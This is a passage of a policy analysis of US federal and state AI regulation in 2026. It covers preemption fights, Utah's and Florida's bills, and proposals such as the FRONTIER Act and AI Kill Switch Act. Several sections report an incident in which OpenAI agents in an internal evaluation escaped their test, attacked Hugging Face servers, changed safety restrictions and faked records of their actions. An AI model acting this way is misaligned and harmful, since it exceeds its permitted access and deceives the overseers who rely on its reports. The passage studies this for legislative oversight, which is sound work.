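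Individual senators' records also suggest that the moratorium vote did not reflect fear of losing control of AI. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, told reporters in September 2026 that the danger from AI was "a real thing". Rand Paul voted with the majority to remove it in 2025 and then blocked the kill switch bill.

A senator who feared superintelligence could also have voted either way. They might have wanted to keep state safety laws because no others were available, or they might have preferred a single strong federal law and seen state laws as a distraction. The amendment let states keep regulating but required nothing of developers.

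### The defence bill and Trump's December order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Trump asked for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and Republican leaders considered putting a new moratorium in the annual defence bill. On 26 November a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the moratorium and a draft executive order against state laws, according to the office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat. Twelve Republican lawmakers in Utah also signed a letter asking Congress to leave the moratorium out of the bill, KPCW (2025) reported.

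Congress left it out, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He did not claim that the order itself cancelled any state law. He told federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
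- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies were to examine whether they could withhold grants from states with such laws, unless the states agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for what AI companies must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state rules.
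- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state laws conflicting with his policy.

Trump justified the order by arguing that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders and interfered with interstate commerce. He did not discuss in the order whether AI itself could become dangerous.

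Laws about dangerous models were still among its likely targets, because most of them require developers to disclose information. A federal disclosure standard would replace state requirements such as publishing a safety plan. Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information.

The order's exemption for child safety laws is narrower than people often suggest. It covers only the law that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, which was not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. He placed no such limit on the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

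### Utah's frontier-model bill

Within weeks, a Republican legislator in Utah, a Republican state, tested how far the White House's opposition went. On 19 January 2026, State Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. According to his announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the bill aimed to guard against "the most severe risks" from advanced AI. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. It would also have protected whistleblowers and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill*.

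The bill was modest. Most of the companies had already promised to write such plans, so those that kept their promises would have had little new to do. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", without naming a clause or a reason. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a modelrepublic commentary that supports the bill, reports that officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable. Axios, which first reported the memo in *Scoop* (2026), interpreted the pressure as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states.

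The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that the White House was opposing Utah's HB 286, a bill framed around child safety, two months after Trump had hinted that he would spare such laws. The bill's other half, which required frontier developers to account for the risks of their models, explains the opposition better than hypocrisy does. *White House blocks Utah AI bill*, from News From The States, reported that separate Utah bills on chatbots that simulate relationships and on deepfakes made without consent kept moving that winter.

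Republican state lawmakers wrote in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing Utah and other states to abandon laws against "risks at leading AI labs", according to a March summary by Mintz. In Utah, though, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. He acted after the memo arrived, and the memo probably influenced the outcome. The committee vote suggests the bill had good prospects before then, but it didn't guarantee a majority on the floor.

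In the floor debate, Fiefia told the story of Adam, a teenager who he said had used a chatbot before taking his own life. Fiefia said the company had skipped its own safety procedures and released the chatbot early to beat a competitor. The same criticism would apply equally well to the release of a model that could help with a cyberattack. But although Fiefia was sponsoring a bill on the most severe risks, he evidently thought a child's death would persuade his colleagues better than a warning about loss of control.

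### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the proposal Trump had asked for in December. The framework is not binding, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It makes more than two dozen recommendations to Congress but gives no detail on how to turn them into law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026).

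David Sacks summed up its subjects as the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Loss of control is not among them. The passage closest to that subject recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to evaluate advanced AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

The White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). It also asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A law like HB 286 would be an obvious candidate for preemption, while a state could keep many of its rules on chatbots for children.

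Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft bill that she called the Trump America AI Act. It broadly followed the same priorities but went further on developer liability and copyright protection, and it would have repealed Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The draft fits her position in 2025, when she opposed preemption until Congress had passed protections to replace the state laws.

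### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis warned for months of an "age of darkness and deceit" if nobody restrained AI, News From The States reported. He asked the Florida legislature to pass an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", SB 482, which would have required parents' consent before minors could use companion chatbots and required companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI. The bill would also have restricted AI-made likenesses and government contracts with certain suppliers, according to *AI Governance*, a summary by the FSU College of Law. None of these provisions dealt with testing frontier models or keeping them under control.

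The state Senate passed the bill with only two Republicans against it. The House, which Republicans also control, never took it up, and it died on 13 March, according to LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026). DeSantis then called a special session for late April with AI as one of its three subjects, the Miami Herald reported. On 28 April the Senate passed the same proposal again by 37 votes to 1, according to *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026).

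Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, again refused to hold a vote. He said nobody had filed a bill on the subject before the session started (Mitchell, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, 2026). He also argued that AI policy belonged to the federal government (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*). That was Trump's position too, but Perez had other reasons to refuse. Under his leadership the House opposed most of what DeSantis wanted (WLRN, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026), and the House and Senate were getting along so badly that they could hardly agree on a budget.

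DeSantis did get a law on data centres. According to *No Dice*, a partisan blog post by shannonjoyradio that praises him, in May he signed SB 484, which lets cities reject the largest centres, limits their water use and stops utilities from shifting the centres' power costs to households. Trump's advisers had orders not to propose overriding state laws of this kind, so DeSantis could sign it without much conflict with Washington.

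### What three governors have said

The table separates the governors' statements about superintelligence or loss of control from their other statements about AI.

| Governor | Superintelligence or loss of control | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ron DeSantis, Florida | Says developers would accept AI "displacing" the central role of humans (October 2026) | Children, jobs, surveillance, bailouts, electricity and water |
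| Spencer Cox, Utah | Wants models kept controllable and sees a growing chance of an "existential event" (September 2026) | Children and chatbots, state authority, chip sales to China |
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Arkansas | Not raised in her 2025 campaign against the moratorium | Children, copyright, likenesses, state authority |

Sanders argued almost entirely from what states had already done. In *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, a release on the governors' letter, the Office of the Governor of Arkansas praised the states' "smart regulations" against misuse.

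DeSantis has also attacked AI companies over job losses. At a press conference in Tampa in May 2026, he asked why their executives were announcing that half of all workers might lose their jobs. He did not think a guaranteed income would make up for that, since most people want to work or start a business, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported.

On 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, DeSantis accused the AI companies of seeking federal intervention to capture their regulators and keep out new competitors. He also suspected them of preparing to ask for a bailout, according to La Nación's *Ron DeSantis, gobernador de Florida, sobre las empresas de IA*. Sacks had made much the same charge of self-interest but used it to argue against new rules, while DeSantis wanted the states to write them.

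DeSantis has used the word "superintelligence" without meaning machines that are smarter than people. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang called data centres "superintelligence factories" in September, DeSantis replied that this meant "surveillance centers".

In October, DeSantis responded to Sam Altman's statement that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," DeSantis said. He went on to call many developers "transhumanists" who were comfortable with AI "even displacing our central role as human beings", according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*.

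This accusation is about what developers want, and it would hold even if every AI system obeyed them. Altman had distinguished everyday harms, such as hacks and scams, from catastrophic ones, including a "serious loss of control". When DeSantis discussed who gets to decide, he was objecting to the trade Altman proposed over everyday harms.

Cox is the clearest example of a governor who came to worry about loss of control, and he changed his position on regulation when he did. In June 2025 he defended Utah's AI law partly because it did not tell companies how to develop their models. The Daily Herald's *States must act* reported that in December he told technology executives that government had no business telling them how to do that, but that if they used their tools "to give my kid a sexualized chat bot, then it's my business". He made the same distinction in Washington a week after the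 White House memo on HB 286. KUER (2026) reported him saying that developing a model to compete with China was "one thing" and selling sexualized chatbots to children in his state was another.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Cox said on CBS News that the chance of an "existential event" was growing (*Transcript*, 2026). He said the Hugging Face breach should concern everyone and that he was "embarrassed" by Congress, but he did not want a moratorium on development.

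The next day Cox published an open letter asking AI companies to make sure that "model capability does not outpace controllability", as quoted in Rascon's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He asked Congress for mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for employees and evaluators who raise concerns, independent evaluation throughout a model's development, and a block on sales of AI chips to China. He wanted these to be a "national floor — not a ceiling", according to FOX 13's *Goc. Cox calls on AI framework to ensure the technology remains*.

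Requiring independent evaluation during development would regulate how companies build models, which Cox had said nine months earlier the government should not do. He still wanted states to keep their powers. He now had a second reason for regulation besides the one about children, and he cited the breach as evidence for it.

His own state's officials were less alarmed. On 15 September Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI policy office, told legislators that much more capable AI could be dangerous but that Utah did not need an "extinction threat plan" yet. Republican representative Ken Ivory was surprised that Boyd wasn't more worried. Republican state senator Dan McCay doubted that government would make things better and feared falling behind China, according to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI*.

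In October Cox signed an order on state agencies' use of AI. It includes technical safeguards against "rogue AI agents", KSL reported in *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*. The order protects the state's own computers and imposes no duties on developers.

At least one other Republican governor besides Cox had asked for federal guardrails by mid-September, according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026). But most of what Republican governors have said in this dispute concerns children, jobs, electricity or the rights of states.

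### One set of rules or fifty

The best case for preemption starts with the burden that differing state laws put on small companies. A twelve-person firm that sells hiring software across the country may have to work out whether each state counts its product as AI, what it must disclose there and what records it must keep. Google can assign a team of lawyers to that, but the small firm may stay out of the stricter states.

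Republicans cite Colorado's 2024 law, which covers both the developers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, called some of the law's requirements vague and technically infeasible. Even Cox has conceded that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind.

For frontier models, the stronger argument is that if developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislators in effect govern people who never voted for them. The federal government also knows more than any state about cyber weapons and foreign threats. The small-firm argument hardly applies, because a bill like HB 286 covers only the largest companies.

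Opponents of preemption answer that no federal law on catastrophic AI risks exists to replace the state laws. If Congress overrides the state laws first and then fails to agree on its own rules, a developer may have no legal duty to publish a safety plan or report a near miss. People could still sue over harm, as McCay pointed out, and hacking would still be a crime, but those laws mostly apply after the damage is done.

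Passing both parts in one bill would not fully solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, warned that Congress can displace state laws at once, but that it would take years to develop methods for measuring loss of control and build a supply of qualified assessors. During those years, the state laws would be gone and the federal system could not yet work.

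Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by letting each state law lapse only when a federal rule on the same subject takes effect. Companies would also still have a reason to support a federal law, because the patchwork of state laws they dislike would continue until they got one. Congress would still have to decide how strict the federal rule should be and whether states could go beyond it, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had to.

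On 22 November, after an election in which Republicans lost governorships and Congress, the National Governors Association's bipartisan AI council proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states protect their residents. The council, whose leaders include Cox and Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana, also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

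The governors wanted federal and state rules not to duplicate or contradict each other, so they partly agreed with critics of a patchwork of state laws. Most state laws would be easy to classify under their plan, but HB 286 would not, because under it the same companies would need one plan to protect children and another to protect the public from their most powerful models.

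## Bills to test and stop the most advanced models

A federal law on frontier models could settle much of the dispute between the federal government and the states. Since 2023, Republicans have written or co-written at least six proposals to license, test or shut down advanced AI systems, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### Forerunners, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page outline for an AI law. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or that use AI in high-risk ways, such as facial recognition. The body could audit licensed companies, which would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The outline included no computing threshold or fines.

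Two months later John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Companies using AI in decisions about jobs, housing or credit would have had to send reports to the Commerce Department. For uses such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice, companies would have had to test their own systems and certify that they met federal standards. The maximum fine was $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it never got a floor vote. The bill would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because a company testing a model in-house is not yet using it for any of those purposes.

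Mitt Romney's group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release, checking each developer's safeguards against people using the model to make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Of the three early proposals, this one most resembles the bills of 2025 and 2026, which also cover models based on how powerful they are.

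### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal dropped licensing in their next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which they introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that only the richest developers can afford.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

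The bill also defines artificial superintelligence. A system would have to meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it did:

- It can work by itself for long stretches towards broad goals.
- It matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.
- It could change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The definition covers some of what others call AGI, because a system that only matched people could qualify. A system that met the definition would not automatically become illegal. The department would study how close models were getting to that point and, within about a year, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalization.

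In their September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, the two senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," Solender reported. They argued that the recent attacks by AI agents left no doubt about what such agents could do to computer networks. The bill had not reached the floor by early December.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal comes from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix,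 *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to Saxena. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, but that is when the draft appeared. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six original sponsors, three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democrats. Houchin mentioned the breach in her statement of support, which Obernolte's office published.

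The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, and each level adds to the one before.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
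| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a government-licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while the licensed assessor judges whether the plan is good enough. Companies would have to publish both sets of findings, with sensitive passages blacked out, whereas the White House accord lets them keep auditors' reports private.

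The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers both misuse and loss of control, whereas Romney's framework covered only misuse.

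The assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak because a 1% chance of doing $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of only $100 million, and a company with billions in sales could easily claim larger benefits. There is also no agreed way to estimate the probability. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would license the assessors, could make the test stricter or leave it almost meaningless.

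Assessors would have to show they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. The bill would also protect assessors, but not developers, from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but an assessor protected from lawsuits has less reason to be careful.

If the secretary of commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could order the developer to stop releasing it, using it internally or developing it further. None of the administration's current measures lets officials stop a company from training a model or using it in-house. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to federal court in Washington.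 Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

The same part of the bill would take some power away from the executive branch by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Howard Lutnick could not have used export controls for that purpose. He might still have cited a lesser danger, because the clause doesn't cover other grounds.

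The new under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This protects small companies from a later expansion of the rules. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

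### The argument over Trahan's revision

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the act's targets. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. If Utah's failed HB 286 had passed, the state could have kept its requirement for child protection plans under the act, but not its requirement for public safety plans.

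On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a different version. It would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

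Trahan had not released the bill's full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text will have to specify who decides whether a state or federal law is more protective. A state rule requiring incident reports within 24 hours is clearly stricter than a federal rule allowing 72. It is harder to compare a state law that requires an audit only every two years but forbids the developer to choose the auditor with a federal law that requires more frequent audits but allows that choice.

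The revision removes much of Republicans' reason to support the bill. Obernolte could present the July version to his party as a single set of national rules in exchange for new duties. Under Trahan's version, companies would take on the federal duties and still have to follow California's rules wherever those were stricter. Trahan has less need for Republican votes in a Democratic House, but she will need some in the Senate.

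### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act is shorter and mostly about emergencies. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Lieu's office posted it, covers a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The department would have to update these definitions every year and, unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could widen them.

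Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes:

- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

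Once the homeland security secretary determined that such an incident had happened, he could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. He would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask him to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Ordinary violations could cost the company $2 million a day, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

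The word "proportionate" matters because hospitals, banks and power companies may come to depend on these systems, and a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or switching customers to an earlier version.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu called it "a common sense idea" and wanted the House to pass it before January. John Kennedy's separate kill switch bill in the Senate had not advanced since Rand Paul blocked it in September.

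### The unpublished Senate bill

The proposal with the most powerful Republican backers is a bill by Thune, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar. On 10 September Semafor described it as the only bill with a real chance before 2027, and expected it as early as the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft, but the senators do not appear to have published the bill by early December.

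Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes what is probably the same draft. Citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, it reports that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

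A duty of care lets companies choose their own methods, which suits Thune's preference for a "light touch", but its strength depends on the official who decides what counts as reasonable. Cruz described the bill on X as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the text follows that description closely, it will leave out loss of control, the risk that had put AI on the front pages that week.

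Advocacy groups tried to influence the draft. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asking for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and minimum federal requirements that states could exceed. The signers included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, as well as consumer groups such as Public Citizen.

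CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report of 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under this draft, the commerce secretary would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let him do it himself. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Republicans who accuse the companies of wanting to write their own rules can fairly cite this draft, although it would let a court take Anthropic's products off the market.

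The table compares the bills with Republican authors that were before Congress in early December 2026.

| Bill | Who it covers | What they must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Submit models for federal testing | Energy Department | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | No floor vote |
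| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Publish safety plans, report incidents, accept audits, obey emergency orders | Commerce Department and attorneys general | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | No floor vote; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Keep a way to shut systems down, report incidents, obey emergency orders | Homeland Security Department | $20 million a day | In committee |
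| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Frontier developers | Take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | Probably the Commerce Department | Not public | No text |

### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act often cite the Hugging Face breach as the reason for it. But the act probably would not have applied to the breach, even if it had been in force when OpenAI's agents began the attack on 11 July 2026.

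OpenAI would almost certainly count as a covered company, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million a year. Lieu and Moran can hardly have meant the act to miss every new model for its first year, though a strict reading might exempt a model launched in 2026 because it earned nothing in 2025.

The act is less clear about which models it covers. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reported that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Under Broadband Breakfast's reading, the act covers only systems that a company offers to others, which would include Sol but not the unreleased model. The department's lawyers could reply that the text defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing, so all of OpenAI's expensive models are covered once the company qualifies.

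The largest obstacle is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting it each time. OpenAI described the breach as happening "during an internal evaluation", which sounds like structured testing.

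The department could also reasonably respond that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet. The act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. But a court could decide either way, because the act doesn't define "other structured testing" and the evaluation was still running while the agents attacked.

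If the department overcame the exception, it would still have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. Nobody died, and the damage was small. The agents had faked some records of their actions, which might count as hiding them from a monitor. Loss of control is arguable, because the agents were pursuing the goal the test had set but used a method nobody wanted. The act's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission, which seems close to what the agents did when they broke out.

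Even if the department had clearly won on all these points, little would have changed in July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, so its report would have been due around 3 August, nearly two weeks after the company told the public. The secretary can't order a shutdown until he knows of an incident, and by 19 July the attack had been over for six days. A shutdown order could have prevented a second attack. To stop the first one, OpenAI would have needed to notice it sooner, and the act does not require companies to watch their systems more closely.

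The FRONTIER Act would have fitted the breach better. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no general exception for tests, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had lost control, which means by around 22 July. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

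The Kill Switch Act fits the breach poorly because it was drafted beforehand. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack, but the posted text is time-stamped 13 July, six days before OpenAI noticed anything. The breach gave Lieu and Moran a strong argument for their bill. They could fix the bill by adding a sentence that applies it to any test in which a system reaches people or computers outside the test.

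### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would prohibit AI that exceeds human thinking across fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department wrote safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

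The ban might apply to systems that already exist. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, which chatbots already have. By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence requires a system to meet all three of its conditions, and their bill calls for studying such systems rather than banning them.

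Neither Roll Call nor Crowell & Moring names a Republican cosponsor. Republican leaders had rejected the bill's central idea before its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Mike Johnson had said he would resist a moratorium on development, and Cruz had called slowing AI down an "impossible endeavor". The day before the unveiling, Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall. He had also denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI. None of the three was commenting on the bill's text, but all of them seem very unlikely to support it.

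Brendan Steinhauser, the former Cornyn campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was more sympathetic, saying Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously". But he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. He has instead called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to seek an agreement but would not wait for one.

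### The September letter and the new caucus

Lawmakers who had written rival bills signed the House letter of 15 September. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led it, and Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu signed, three months after Lieu had dismissed the other two's draft. The ten signers asked leaders to work with committees, the other party and the Senate to pass guardrails "as soon as practicable", FedScoop reported. They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills on AI oversight, security and transparency without choosing one, which made the letter easy to sign but left Johnson with no particular bill to schedule.

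Moran was not among the signers, but in November he joined Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, as a co-chair of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to help write AI bills and respond quickly to incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, they would ask contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what had gone wrong, then brief Congress. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. It could still help on the first day of an emergency, whereas a committee might take weeks to organise a hearing.

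Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were setting up an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses in September. Solender reported that they too wanted to start work on a federal framework. With several groups drafting frameworks, members can easily support AI legislation in general without accepting the compromises in any one bill.

### Where the bills stop

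Committees are the first obstacle, partly because AI falls under so many of them. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split up. The FRONTIER Act still went to two, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But by the end of November, he and Trahan were disagreeing about the text.

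A Democratic House may not solve this problem. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

None of the 11 bills that the Science Committee passed in July had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Johnson sent members home until after the election. This Congress ends on 3 January, and the defence bill takes up much of the time left. Negotiators have cleared the chip measures for inclusion in that bill, so they would not need a separate floor vote. A bill on frontier models would need either to be added to a larger bill or to have enough agreement to pass quickly.

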